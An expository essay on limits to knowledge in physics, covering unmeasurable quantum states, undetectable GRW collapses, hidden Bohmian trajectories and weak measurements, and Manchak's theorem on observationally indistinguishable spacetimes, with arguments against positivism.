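One limit on knowledge follows from the standard rules of quantum mechanics, whichever version of the theory is true. Tumulka's *The "Unromantic Pictures" of Quantum Theory* (2006) illustrates it with spin, a property of electrons and some other particles. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives one of two results, "up" or "down". If the electron has spin up along the vertical axis z, a measurement along z gives "up" with certainty, and a measurement at an angle θ to z gives "up" with probability cos²(θ/2). If it has spin down along z, the probability of "up" at angle θ is sin²(θ/2).

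Alice prepares a batch of electrons in one of two ways. She either tosses a coin for each electron and gives it spin up along the z axis for heads and spin down for tails, or does the same along a horizontal axis x, with spin right for heads and spin left for tails. She records every toss in a notebook and hands the electrons to Bob, who tries to work out which axis she used.

Suppose Bob measures each electron at an angle θ to z. If Alice used z, the probability of "up" is

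½cos²(θ/2) + ½sin²(θ/2) = ½

If she used x, and Bob's direction makes an angle φ with x, the probability is

½cos²(φ/2) + ½sin²(φ/2) = ½

For example, Bob might choose the direction 60° from z and 30° from x. Electrons with spin up along z then have a 75% probability of giving "up", and those with spin down have a 25% probability. For electrons with spin right and left, the probabilities are about 93% and 7%. Both pairs average 50%, so Bob sees an even mixture of results in either case.

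More elaborate experiments don't help, even ones on many electrons together. The probability of every result depends only on the density matrix of what Bob receives, which is a weighted average over the states Alice might have prepared. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, the calculation for one electron is

along z: ½(1, 0; 0, 0) + ½(0, 0; 0, 1) = (½, 0; 0, ½)

along x: ½(½, ½; ½, ½) + ½(½, −½; −½, ½) = (½, 0; 0, ½)

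The coin tosses matter because, if Alice instead made exactly fifty electrons of each kind, Bob could usually tell which axis she had used by measuring all hundred along z. He would count exactly fifty ups every time if she had used z, but only about 8% of the time if she had used x.

Alice can prove that she knows something Bob does not by naming a direction for each electron and predicting with certainty the result of a measurement along it. Tumulka concludes that there is a fact about which kind of batch it is, although Bob cannot determine that fact from the electrons.

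Cowan and Tumulka call this a limitation to knowledge, even though the answer is in Alice's notebook, because the example concerns what anyone can learn by experimenting on the electrons. They include Alice to convince a sceptic that there is an answer. They also imagine that she burns the notebook. Nobody would then know how she had prepared each electron, but it is hard to believe that burning the notebook would make the electrons themselves indefinite.

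### Why nobody can measure a single wave function

Quantum mechanics uses a mathematical object called the wave function to calculate the probabilities of measurement results. For an electron's spin, knowing the wave function means knowing the direction along which the spin is up. Suppose Alice chooses any direction and prepares one electron with its spin up along it. As Tumulka's *Bohmian Mechanics* (2018) explains, Bob cannot find out her choice from the electron. If he measures the spin along the vertical z axis and gets "up", he learns only that her direction is more likely to point above the horizontal than below it. Measuring again won't help, because the electron now has spin up along z, whatever its direction was before.

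A better instrument would not solve the problem. Spin right along x is an equal combination, or superposition, of up and down along z:

|right⟩ = (|up⟩ + |down⟩)/√2

An experiment can distinguish two states with certainty only if they are orthogonal, as spin up and spin down along the same axis are. Spin up and spin right are not orthogonal, so any device that always displays "up" for electrons with spin up will also display "up" at least half the time for electrons with spin right. Most pairs of wave functions are not orthogonal, so no device can identify an arbitrary wave function with certainty.

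Bob does much better if Alice gives him thousands of electrons and tells him that they all have the same spin direction. He can measure a third of them along each of three perpendicular axes. If 75% give "up" along z, the direction is about 60° from z, and the percentages for the other two axes determine the rest of the direction. His estimate improves with more electrons. The large batch in the earlier example was no use to him because its electrons had different directions, which Alice had chosen by coin toss.

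Bob cannot make the copies himself, because quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies an unknown wave function. Some physicists have suggested that a technique called protective measurement can reveal the wave function of a single system. Cowan and Tumulka point out that the technique restores the original wave function after each of many weak interactions, so in effect it supplies the copies.

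### Collapses that no experiment reliably detects

The standard equation of quantum mechanics allows a superposition to spread from a particle to a measuring device, leaving the device's pointer in a superposition of two positions. Nobody ever sees this happen. In the 1980s Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed changing the equation. In their theory, now usually called GRW, the wave function collapses at random moments, about 10⁻¹⁶ times per second for each particle. Each collapse concentrates the wave function around a random point, to within about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

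A single particle collapses about once every 300 million years on average. But a pointer with 10²³ particles undergoes about ten million collapses a second, and any one of them is enough to end a superposition of the whole pointer. GRW theory therefore agrees with standard quantum mechanics about small systems and explains why pointers have definite positions. Their predictions differ slightly, so an experiment could refute GRW, although Tumulka reported in 2006 that no experiment had yet been able to test the difference.

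The individual collapses are much harder to get at. Cowan and Tumulka consider an object in an equal superposition of two well-separated places:

ψ = (|here⟩ + |there⟩)/√2

Suppose a collapse occurs in a given period with probability p, ignoring the chance of more than one. After a collapse, the object is either here or there, with equal probability. If no collapse occurs, it is still in state ψ. If the object contains ten billion particles, a collapse would occur about every twelve days on average, so p need not be tiny.

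An experimenter who knows ψ can test at the end of the period whether the object is still in that state. If there was no collapse, the object always passes. If there was one, it passes half the time. Failure therefore proves that a collapse occurred, but passing does not prove that none did. If she answers "collapse" when the object fails and "no collapse" when it passes, the probability that she is right is

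(1 − p) × 1 + p × ½ = 1 − p/2

No experiment does better when p is at most 2/3. For p = ½, she is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For p = 0.1, she is right 95% of the time, but always answering "no collapse" would be right 90% of the time. When p is above 2/3, no experiment beats always answering "collapse", because an object that passes the test has still undergone a collapse with probability p/(2 − p), which is then more than half.

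The test can be informative even when it doesn't beat guessing. For p = 0.8, the object fails the test 40% of the time, and each failure proves that a collapse occurred. No result can prove that a collapse didn't occur, because that result would have to be possible for ψ but impossible for both here and there. Since ψ is a combination of those two states, any result that is impossible for both is also impossible for ψ.

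The experimenter cannot do better by monitoring the object throughout the period, because any measurement that yields information about collapses also changes the wave function, and with it the pattern of later collapses. To prove this, Cowan and Tumulka suppose that some measurement left the object undisturbed and gave even slight evidence of a collapse. The experimenter could then repeat it until the evidence was overwhelming, and would exceed the limit of 1 − p/2.

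This limit is not always severe. If the object starts in an equal superposition of ten places, it passes the test only one time in ten after a collapse. The experimenter is then right with probability 1 − p/10, or 95% when p = ½. Cowan and Tumulka's definition calls for little chance of guessing correctly, so this case fits it only loosely.

The limit is far stricter for an experimenter who does not know the initial wave function. If all possible initial wave functions are equally likely, no experiment gives her any information about whether a collapse occurred, so the probability of a collapse remains p whatever result she gets.

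### The wave function of the universe

Several versions of quantum mechanics assign a wave function to the whole universe. Nobody can measure this wave function exactly, because nobody has copies of the universe to experiment on. In *Typical Quantum States of the Universe are Observationally Indistinguishable*, Chen and Tumulka (2024) argue that even a rough measurement is very probably impossible.

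Chen and Tumulka assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, or disorder. Philosophers call this assumption the Past Hypothesis, and many use it to explain why entropy has increased ever since. A vast number of wave functions fit this description. They form a space whose dimension, d₀, is the largest number of wave functions in it that are orthogonal to one another. Chen and Tumulka use 1 followed by 10⁸⁰ zeros as an illustrative figure for d₀. They also assume that the actual initial wave function is typical, meaning it is like the overwhelming majority in this space.

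Their results depend on a theorem about spaces of very high dimension. Consider any possible result of any experiment. Each wave function in the space gives that result a certain probability. For all but a fraction ε of the wave functions, this probability differs from the average by at most

1/√(εd₀)

If d₀ were only 10¹⁰⁰, at most one wave function in 10²⁰ would give a probability that differs from the average by more than 10⁻⁴⁰. An electron's spin, by contrast, has dimension 2. One in ten of all spin states gives "up" along z a probability of at least 90%, so Bob learns something from a single measurement.

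It follows that no result can reliably distinguish more than a tiny fraction of the pairs of wave functions, at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁹ of them if d₀ = 10¹⁰⁰. A result does not provide even weak evidence for one typical wave function over another, because the result is almost equally probable under both. Someone who starts out treating all the wave functions as equally likely should still treat nearly all of them as almost equally likely after seeing the result. These limits would apply even to an observer who could experiment on the whole universe at once.

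The claims about weak evidence and about updating one's beliefs do not cover extremely improbable results. Any detailed record of observations is improbable, just as any particular sequence of a thousand coin tosses is, so Chen and Tumulka check whether this gap matters by estimating how many different records there could be. All the world's computers can store about 10²⁶ bytes, so the number of possible records is less than a 1 followed by 10³⁰ zeros. This number is negligible compared with d₀, so results improbable enough to escape the theorem would practically never occur.

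Any two typical wave functions are nearly orthogonal, so some experiment would distinguish them almost perfectly. But choosing that experiment requires already knowing at least one of the two wave functions. If an experiment is chosen without this knowledge, its results will have nearly the same probabilities under nearly all wave functions.

Classical physics has no comparable limit. In a classical world, the exact initial arrangement of the particles determines how a coin lands, so seeing heads might rule out half the possible arrangements.

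The theorem concerns the initial wave function, but in GRW theory observers can know much more about the present one. Someone in a GRW universe who finds Schrödinger's cat alive learns that the wave function has collapsed from a superposition of alive and dead to that of a live cat, but she learns almost nothing new about the initial wave function.

Chen and Tumulka's argument depends on typicality, which they assume and do not derive from observation. If the initial wave function belongs to the tiny exceptional fraction, observations might reveal more about it. Chen and Tumulka also allow that we can learn something from theoretical considerations where observation does not help. For example, a physicist might prefer a wave function that follows from a simple law, but she would then be relying on simplicity, a theoretical virtue.

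### The argument against positivism

Cowan and Tumulka use these cases to argue against a view they call positivism. It holds that a statement is unscientific or even meaningless if nobody can test it, and that a quantity has no definite value if nobody can measure it. They suspect that no one would defend the view in quite this form, but they think physicists reason from it very often, especially about quantum mechanics.

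Such reasoning has sometimes worked well. In the late nineteenth century, physicists who believed in the ether could not detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald proposed that moving objects contract by just the amount needed to hide the motion. Einstein argued instead that there is no such thing as the Earth's speed relative to the ether, and physicists came to agree with him.

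The electrons are a counterexample to the general principle. There is a fact about which axis Alice used, but quantum mechanics implies that no experiment on the electrons will reveal it. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that whatever cannot be measured does not exist. Tumulka likes to quote the physicist John Bell, who thought that admitting things we cannot see showed "a decent humility, and not just a lamentable addiction to metaphysics".

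In *Limitations to Genuine Measurements in Ontological Models of Quantum Mechanics*, Tumulka (2022) argues that every version of quantum mechanics includes facts that nobody can discover. He therefore considers it misplaced to criticise particular versions for including such facts, as physicists have done. He considers any theory that describes a system's complete real state and agrees with the predictions of quantum mechanics. He assumes that for every wave function, experimenters can perform the standard test of whether a system has it. He then proves that if such a theory is true, no experiment reveals the complete real state, even approximately.

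None of this threatens constructive empiricists, who never denied that there are facts beyond observation.

### What a positivist can still say

A positivist can reply that anyone in Alice's laboratory could have watched her choose the axis. The example refutes the claim that every fact about a system's preparation can be recovered from the system, but not the weaker claim that every fact is one that somebody could have observed. If Alice burns her notebook, the fact is lost as the song of an extinct bird is lost, and few positivists would deny that the bird sang.

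GRW collapses would be a better counterexample, since nobody chooses them or writes them down. But they happen only if GRW theory or something like it is true, and a positivist can treat the theory as a tool for making predictions. Cowan and Tumulka argue that nobody can deny the collapses and keep the theory, but their argument matters only to someone who already believes the theory.

The positivist might also deny that Alice's two batches differ in themselves. Her predictions seem to show that each electron has a definite wave function, but Leifer's *Is the quantum state real?* (2014) points out that a similar argument mistakenly assumes that a system has only the properties we can measure. Suppose, as in a toy theory by the physicist Robert Spekkens, that an electron's spin is really in one of four states. Spin up means state 1 or 2, spin down means 3 or 4, spin right means 1 or 3, and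 spin left means 2 or 4. Measuring along z reveals only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, so Alice's predictions still come true. Yet each state occurs a quarter of the time in both of her batches. The batches would then be physically the same, and Bob would lack only a fact about Alice.

This answers the example well, but it is awkward for a positivist because no experiment in the toy theory reveals which of the four states an electron is in. The toy theory also covers measurements along only three perpendicular axes. Tumulka (2022), in *Empirically Equivalent Distributions in Ontological Models of Quantum Mechanics*, proves that the same construction cannot work for all directions.

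To see why, suppose that batches Bob cannot tell apart always contain the same real states in the same proportions. An even mixture of up and down along one axis is then the same batch as an even mixture along any other. Every real state in it could have come from preparing an electron up or down along any axis, so the state must already determine what a measurement along that axis would show. For three directions at 120° to one another, an electron with spin up along one gives "up" along another with probability cos²(60°) = ¼. The predetermined results for any two of these directions therefore agree for a quarter of the electrons. But each electron has three such results, each "up" or "down", so at least two must be the same. The proportions of agreement for the three pairs should then add up to at least 1, but they add up to only ¾.

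Some batches that Bob cannot tell apart must therefore really be different. A theorem that Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph published in 2012 also leads to this conclusion. They showed that an electron's real state includes its wave function, but their proof, unlike Tumulka's, assumes that systems prepared separately have independent real states.

Both proofs assume that an electron has a real state, which determines the probabilities of its measurement results. A committed positivist can reject this assumption. *Tractatus Quanticum* (2025) defends a similar view, that all knowledge belongs to some perspective within the world and that the idea of an absolute, inaccessible reality is useless. It ends with the sentence "What we do not have information about, we must pass over in silence." On such a view, Alice has information that Bob lacks, but there is no further question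 about what the electrons are like apart from any perspective.

No experiment can refute this position, since it shares all the predictions of quantum mechanics. But a positivist who holds it cannot explain Alice's unfailing predictions by what the electrons are like, and can say only that the rules of quantum mechanics imply them. Realists believe in electrons largely because they want a fuller explanation.

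## How the two limits differ and when one produces the other

Underdetermination and inaccessible facts can each occur without the other. Defining both in the same notation helps show when one leads to the other.

A theory T allows a set of possibilities. Each possibility m settles everything that T describes, including the observable facts, written O(m). Two theories are empirically equivalent if they allow exactly the same set of values of O. A quantity q is inaccessible in T if T allows two possibilities, m and n, such that

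O(m) = O(n) but q(m) ≠ q(n)

Someone in situation m could then observe everything observable without learning whether q has the value q(m) or q(n). O can be limited to what a particular observer could observe, so a fact may be inaccessible from Earth but accessible from a distant galaxy.

For a probabilistic theory, O(m) is the probability of every result of every experiment. This makes the definition of inaccessibility strict. Spin direction counts as accessible because electrons with spin up and spin right give different probabilities, although nobody can determine the direction from a single electron. Experimenters who cannot repeat an experiment many times know less than O(m), and may miss facts that the definition counts as accessible.

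### A box with hidden bits

Suppose a box that nobody can open has a lamp on top. According to theory A, the box contains two hidden bits, left and right, each 0 or 1, and the lamp is on when they differ. According to theory B, it contains one hidden bit, and the lamp is on when that bit is 1.

| Lamp | Theory A (left, right) | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| off | 0, 0 or 1, 1 | 0 |
| on | 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 |

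Both theories allow the lamp to be on or off, so they are empirically equivalent. In theory A, the left bit is inaccessible, because it can be 0 or 1 whatever the lamp does. Theory B has only one bit, and the lamp shows its value, so nothing the theory describes is inaccessible.

Simplicity may favour B. But suppose that A is true and the lamp is on. The bits are then either 0, 1 or 1, 0, and neither arrangement is simpler than the other. If all four arrangements were equally likely to begin with,

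P(left = 1 | on) = P(left = 1 and right = 0) / P(on) = ¼ / ½ = ½

The lamp rules out half of the arrangements but leaves the probability of the left bit where it was.

This depends on the even starting probabilities. If the right bit is 1 in nine boxes out of ten, a lit lamp means the left bit is 0 with 90% probability. An inaccessible quantity can therefore be easy to guess. Cowan and Tumulka's notion of a limitation to knowledge is narrower because it also requires that nobody could guess the fact with much chance of being right.

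### From a hidden fact to rival theories, and back

We can add to theory A the claim that the left bit is 0 or that it is 1. Both resulting theories still allow the lamp to be on or off, depending on the right bit, so they are equivalent rivals.

Inaccessible quantities do not always produce such rivals. Suppose the lamp is on only when both bits are 1. The left bit is still inaccessible, because the lamp is off for both 0, 0 and 1, 0. But the lamp can be on only if the left bit is 1, so a lit lamp would refute the claim that the left bit is 0. In general, if we extend a theory by adding "q has value v", and separately by adding "q has value w", the results are equivalent rivals only if v and w are compatible with exactly the same observations. Inaccessibility guarantees only that some pair of values has at least one compatible observation in common.

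If the lamp in this second example is off, we can never determine whether the left bit is 0 or 1, even though the two claims are not empirically equivalent. With equal starting probabilities, an unlit lamp makes 0 twice as likely as 1, and there is nothing further to observe. So evidence can permanently fail to decide between hypotheses that could have made different predictions.

Two theories can also be equivalent when neither describes anything inaccessible. Suppose theory B's hidden bit is a spring, which is tight when the lamp is on and slack when it is off. In theory C, the box contains a magnet, which points north when the lamp is on and south when it is off. Someone who believes B can work out the state of the spring from the lamp, and someone who believes C can work out the direction of the magnet, but neither can learn whether the box contains a spring or a magnet.

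We can express this as an inaccessible fact by combining the theories. The combined theory allows every possibility of B and every possibility of C, and the value of q is whichever of the two theories is true. Because B and C are equivalent, each possibility of B has a counterpart in C with the same observable facts and a different value of q. So q is inaccessible in the combined theory.

The same derivation works for any two equivalent theories that really disagree. It fails for theory B and a copy of B with 0 and 1 exchanged, because no fact about the box corresponds to the choice of labels. Norton suspects that most familiar examples of equivalence are like this. Theories A and B really disagree, because A has four possibilities and B has two, so no change of labels turns one into the other.

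### Facts that stay hidden whichever theory is true

Even if we knew which version of quantum mechanics is true, some facts would remain hidden because, by Tumulka's theorem, no experiment reveals a system's complete real state. For an electron's spin, the proof needs only a little arithmetic.

Suppose some experiment did reveal an electron's real state. An electron with spin down always fails a test for spin up, so it is never in a real state that has any chance of passing. In the same way, an electron with spin left is never in a real state that could pass a test for spin right. If a real state could pass both tests, the experiment would never find it in an electron with spin down or spin left. But every spin state is a combination of spin down and spin left, and a result that is impossible for both is impossible for any combination of them. So no electron is ever in a real state that could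 pass both tests.

The same reasoning applies to any two directions, so the real states that could pass the tests for up, down and right form three groups that do not overlap. An electron with spin right passes the tests for up and down half the time each, so it has at least a 50% chance of being in each of those groups. It always passes the test for right, so it is certain to be in that group too. These chances add up to at least 200%, which is impossible for groups that do not overlap.

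### Can theoretical virtues settle particular facts?

Cowan and Tumulka suggest that theoretical virtues may help us identify laws but often not particular facts. They compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns a mathematical statement that a formal system can neither prove nor refute, but that mathematicians can recognise as true by reasoning from outside the system. Somewhat similarly, when no experiment can decide between two theories, we may still be able to guess the right laws because they are simpler, more natural or more elegant, though less reliably than we can judge Gödel's statement. For a quantity such as the number of collapses, however, we often know no more than the probabilities we started with.

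The part about laws depends on the assumption that simple theories are more likely to be true. If a factory made nine two-bit boxes for every one-bit box, theory B would have only a 10% chance of being true despite its simplicity. We have no similar data on how common simple laws are among universes.

Realists can reply that scientists who ignored simplicity would never draw conclusions that go beyond their data. But when theories make different predictions, later observations can show that a choice was wrong, and scientists can learn from experience how far to trust simplicity. No observation can ever correct a choice between theories that make all the same predictions. A realist therefore has to extend a habit that works in cases we can check to cases nobody can check, which van Fraassen and Bub would not do.

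The part about particular facts has exceptions. One may be the initial state of the universe, which Chen and Tumulka think observation can hardly narrow down. Averaging over all the wave functions that the Past Hypothesis allows gives a density matrix, ρ₀, whose predictions are nearly the same as those of a typical one. Since ρ₀ is also much simpler, they see some reason to suppose that the universe began in the state ρ₀ rather than with a single wave function. They also expect the Past Hypothesis to be simple if it is a law, and would not complicate it to account for details such as the shape of Ireland.

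Simplicity can play this part because one candidate stands out and physicists can treat it as a law. In theory A, the arrangements 0, 1 and 1, 0 are mirror images, so neither is simpler. Even a value that stands out may be no more probable than the others. For example, suppose a box contains a million bits, each set by a coin toss, and a lamp that is off when an even number of them are 1. If the lamp is off, the simplest arrangement is all zeros, but it is only as probable as any other arrangement with an even number of ones. Similarly, GRW already gives the probability of each pattern of collapses, so a pattern's simplicity is no further reason to expect it.

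### Pilot-wave theory and its rivals

Pilot-wave theory, also called Bohmian mechanics, contains both limits. It combines a wave function ψ, which obeys the standard equation of quantum mechanics, with particles that always have definite positions. For one particle of mass M without spin, we can write ψ = Re^(iS/ħ), where R is the size of the wave function, S/ħ is its phase and ħ is a constant of nature. The particle's velocity is

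v = ∇S/M

so it moves in the direction in which S increases fastest. The theory also assumes that the particle's starting position is random, with probability density |ψ|². The law of motion then ensures that its position has this distribution at every later time, in agreement with standard quantum mechanics. In an experiment with two slits, the wave passes through both slits and each particle through one. The particles tend to arrive where |ψ|² is large, which produces bright and dark bands on a screen.

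Physicists often call the particle positions "hidden variables". Tumulka considers the name misleading, because experimenters can measure a position as accurately as they like. But the measurement changes the wave function and therefore the particle's later path, so nobody can watch a particle follow the path it would have taken undisturbed.

This leaves room for other laws of motion. Deotto and Ghirardi, in *Bohmian Mechanics Revisited*, showed that infinitely many of them give the same statistics. For particles with probability density ρ and velocity v,

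∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv)

The right side is the net rate at which probability flows into a small region. If we add a velocity j/ρ, where j is a flow with ∇·j = 0, the right side becomes −∇·(ρv) − ∇·j. Its value is the same as before, because j carries as much into every region as out of it. The particles follow different paths, but the density remains |ψ|².

If we ignore spin, a hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state has the same S everywhere at any one time, so the electron stands still under the standard law. A rival law could make the electron circle an axis through the nucleus. The circling would not change the probability density, because that depends only on the distance from the nucleus.

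That law would be arbitrary, because nothing about the atom picks out one axis. Deotto and Ghirardi therefore required serious rivals to meet further conditions. Observers who face different directions, stand in different places or move steadily relative to each other must agree about the paths, even though nobody can detect them. The theory must also be able to describe isolated systems. Infinitely many laws still meet these conditions. In other rivals, such as Edward Nelson's stochastic mechanics, particles move partly at random.

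Suppose a physicist knows the wave function in a symmetrical two-slit experiment and detects an electron on the upper half of the screen. If she accepts the standard law, she can infer that it came through the upper slit, because by symmetry the sideways velocity is zero on the centre line and no electron ever crosses it. Under a rival law, electrons might cross the line, and this one might have come through the lower slit. So the path is hidden from her only because the law is underdetermined. If she accepts the standard law for its simplicity, her belief about this electron's path also rests indirectly on simplicity, and the same is true of any other virtue she might use to choose a law.

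A physicist who doesn't know the wave function cannot calculate the velocity from the position, even if he is certain of the standard law. Cowan and Tumulka report that no machine could correctly display the velocity of a particle with an arbitrary, unknown wave function. The velocity is therefore inaccessible to him within a single theory.

### Do weak measurements reveal the paths?

An experiment that tracked particles without disturbing them would decide between the laws of motion. Some physicists think weak measurements come close to doing this. An ordinary measurement of position confines the wave function to a small region. A weak measurement, which Yakir Aharonov, David Albert and Lev Vaidman described in 1988, barely changes the wave function but gives a very noisy reading. Experimenters reduce the noise by averaging many readings. If single readings scatter by about a millimetre,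 the average of a million is accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre.

In 2007 Howard Wiseman used this idea to define the velocity of a particle at a position x. Experimenters prepare many particles with the same wave function, measure the position of each one weakly, and then measure it in the ordinary way a short time τ later. They select the runs in which the later measurement gave x. If the weak readings in those runs average x̄, then

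v(x) = (x − x̄)/τ

as τ shrinks towards zero. Quantum mechanics predicts that the result will equal ∇S/M, the velocity in the standard law. In 2011 Sacha Kocsis and colleagues carried out a similar experiment on photons passing through two slits, and the paths they reconstructed resembled those of pilot-wave theory.

In *The (un)detectability of trajectories in pilot-wave theory*, Fankhauser (2025) argues that such experiments do not reveal particles' paths. To treat (x − x̄)/τ as a velocity, we have to assume that the particles found at x were at x̄ during the weak measurement. The assumption would be justified if the ordinary measurement followed immediately. After a delay, whether it holds depends on how the particles moved in the meantime, which is what the experiment was meant to discover. Fankhauser shows that, for particles with smooth, deterministic paths, the assumption is equivalent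 to the standard law. Under a rival law, the particles found at x generally came from somewhere other than x̄, but the readings still average x̄.

Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì (2008), in *On the Weak Measurement of Velocity in Bohmian Mechanics*, explain that the readings would average to the wrong position because a weak measurement causes a slight disturbance. Under the standard law, the disturbance does not affect the velocity, because it changes the size of the wave function but not its phase. Under a rival law, it changes the velocity slightly, by an amount that depends on the reading. If the readings scatter by about 1,000 units, this change is about one part in a thousand. But because the readings are so large, even this slight link between reading and velocity shifts the calculated velocity by about one unit, which is exactly the amount needed to make the result match the standard law.

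Dürr and colleagues nevertheless call the procedure a genuine measurement of velocity if the standard law is true, because the particles' velocities then explain the result. If a rival law is true, the procedure doesn't measure velocity. Their view is consistent with the proof that no machine can measure an arbitrary particle's velocity, since the procedure needs many particles with the same wave function. They agree with Fankhauser that the laws all predict the same readings, so a physicist cannot use the readings to choose between the laws.

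Even a correct average might not apply to each particle. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) quotes Wiseman's own warning that the result is strictly a mean velocity, and that noise could mask differences between particles at the same position. *The Trouble with Weak Values* (2026) objects that he still attributes the result to "a particle at position x". According to *Robust weak-measurement protocol for Bohmian velocities* (2012), physicists can interpret the result as the velocity of either Bohmian particles or, in orthodox terms, a fluid-like flow.

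Wiseman also made a more modest argument, that his definition gives a physical reason to prefer the standard law because the definition would make sense to a physicist who knew no quantum mechanics. Fankhauser replies that weak measurements can give results that nobody would take literally. Consider a particle that could be in any of three boxes. It starts in the state (A + B + C)/√3, and experimenters select the runs in which a later measurement finds it in the state (A + B − C)/√3. The average weak reading for the number of particles in a box is that box's contribution to the overlap between the two states, divided by the total overlap. The contributions are ⅓, ⅓ and −⅓, and the total is ⅓, so the averages are 1, 1 and −1, even though box C does not contain minus one particle. Treating a weak average as a real property therefore needs a separate argument, but the standard law's simplicity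 may still be a reason to prefer it.

Other physicists have used experiments to argue against pilot-wave theory. In *Actual and weak actual values in Bohmian mechanics*, Ye (2025) argues that the contradiction in a recent challenge of this kind is only apparent. Berthold-Georg Englert and colleagues made an older challenge, based on an experiment they proposed in 1992. In Fankhauser's version, a particle's wave function splits between a left and a right arm, which later cross. Each arm has a row of spins that flip when the particle's wave passes them.

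According to pilot-wave theory, a particle in the left arm turns back at the crossing and leaves on the left. It is then in the part of the wave that came through the right arm, so experimenters who read the spins afterwards will find flipped spins in the right arm, where the particle never was. This happens only if the flips have not moved anything by the time the particle reaches the crossing. Otherwise, the two parts of the wave no longer act together on the particle, and it does not turn back.

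Pilot-wave theory predicts the same results for the spins as standard quantum mechanics, although critics called such paths "surrealistic" and took them as evidence that the theory is false. Pilot-wave theory conflicts only with the assumption that the flipped spins mark the particle's path. Standard quantum mechanics does not support this assumption, because it does not assign paths to particles.

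## The global shape of spacetime: which limit is it?

An observer's location makes some facts inaccessible, such as the present state of a galaxy whose light will never reach Earth. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that the overall shape of the universe may be hidden for the same reason. In this theory, spacetime is the four-dimensional collection of all events, where an event is a place at a moment. Einstein's equation relates the curvature of spacetime around each event to the matter there, but it leaves open much of the global structure, such as whether space is finite and whether a traveller could return to her own past.

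### What an observer can see

Nothing travels faster than light, so an observer can receive signals only from a limited set of events, which make up her past light cone. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach Earth, so the past light cone of someone on Earth now includes the Sun as it was nine minutes ago, but not the Sun as it is now. She has excellent reasons to believe that the Sun is still shining, but she has to infer it from earlier events.

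In practice, an observer sees much less than her whole past light cone. Butterfield (2014), in *On Under-determination in Cosmology*, notes that the universe was opaque to light for about its first 400,000 years. The arguments below set such obstacles aside and concern what she could conclude about the rest of spacetime if she had complete knowledge of her past light cone.

In *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, Norton (2009) pictures an ant on an infinite flat sheet of paper. The ant can survey only a square 100 feet wide around it. If someone rolled the sheet into a cylinder one mile around, the ant's patch would look exactly the same. Rolling paper doesn't stretch it, so measuring triangles, as Gauss did, would not reveal the difference.

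A determined ant could walk in a straight line for a mile and find itself back where it started. In an expanding universe, even light may be unable to complete the trip. In 1977 the philosopher David Malament gave an example with one dimension of space, which shrinks and then expands in proportion to cosh t, or (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, where t is time. If x measures position in a way that ignores the changing scale, and the speed of light is 1, light covers a distance dx = dt/cosh t in a short time dt. Over the whole of history, a ray of light covers

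∫ dt/cosh t = π

An observer therefore never sees further than π in either direction, even if she lives for ever. She could not tell whether space is an infinite line or a circle with a circumference of 2π, because on the circle she would never see the same place from both sides.

### Manchak's theorem

Malament called a spacetime A observationally indistinguishable from a spacetime B if, for every event in A, there is an event in B whose past light cone has exactly the same geometry. No observer in A can then rule out that she is in B. The reverse need not hold, because observers in B may see things that nobody in A sees. Clark Glymour had earlier proposed a stricter, symmetric definition. Malament thought the symmetry unnecessary, since what observers in A can learn does not depend on what observers in B can learn.

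Malament conjectured that almost every spacetime has such a counterpart, and Manchak (2009) proved it in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* According to the theorem, if a spacetime A is not "causally bizarre" and satisfies a given set of local conditions, whatever they are, then there is a different spacetime B that satisfies the same conditions, and A is observationally indistinguishable from B.

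A causally bizarre spacetime contains an event whose past light cone is the whole of spacetime. An observer there could see everything, including her own future, so such spacetimes allow a kind of time travel. A condition is local if it depends only on the immediate surroundings of each event. Einstein's equation and the usual restrictions on how matter and energy can behave are local.

Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, sketches the proof in simpler terms. The proof starts with a list of events in A, called p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, such that every event in A lies in the past light cone of at least one of them. Such a list always exists. Because A is not causally bizarre, each event on the list has some region outside its past light cone.

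The next step is to join infinitely many copies of A into a chain, B. The first and second copies each have a slit in the same place, outside the past light cone of p₁. The lower edge of each slit is joined to the upper edge of the other, so a traveller who enters the slit in one copy comes out in the other. A slit outside the past light cone of p₂ connects the second copy to the third in the same way, and the chain continues in this pattern. The first copy preserves the past light cone of p₁, the third preserves that of p₂, and the fifth that of p₃, while the even-numbered copies serve as connectors.

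An observer at p₁ in the first copy cannot detect the slit, because it is outside her past light cone and no signal that came through it can reach her. The same is true for the other events on the list. Every observer in A, along with everything she can see, is in the past light cone of one of these events, so she has a counterpart in B with exactly the same past.

Cutting and joining also leaves the surroundings of each event as they were in A, apart from the rims of the slits, which the construction removes. B therefore obeys Einstein's equation if A does. It needs no new laws, whereas Poincaré's spherical space needed an extra force to hide its geometry. Observers couldn't use stars or radiation to tell B from A either, because, as Malament points out, the chain can copy matter along with geometry.

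Observers can detect some global features of spacetime if they exist, but can't rule them out if they don't. Malament notes that if a path through spacetime returns to its own past, some observer will be able to see all of it. If there is no such path, no observer can ever be certain of that, because a different spacetime that fits everything she can observe could contain one outside her past light cone.

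Manchak claims that even the combined observations of every possible observer in A could not distinguish A from B. This is right if the observations are separate reports with no information about how they fit together, since each report has a match somewhere in B. Someone who also knew how all the past light cones overlapped, and that no report was missing, could reconstruct A, but no observer in A ever receives all the reports.

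### One theory, two spacetimes

Manchak concludes that observation underdetermines the global structure of spacetime. He holds general relativity fixed throughout, so his argument, unlike Quine's, does not rely on revising other beliefs.

Norton denies that this is underdetermination of theory by evidence, because general relativity allows both A and B and so there is no rival theory. The theorem shows mainly that an observer cannot deduce which spacetime she is in. Nobody can deduce from past observations that energy will be conserved tomorrow either, yet scientists have good inductive reasons to expect it. The theorem does not show that every induction fails, though Norton grants that it defeats some. For example, an observer may infer that every local law she knows holds everywhere and still be unable to exclude B.

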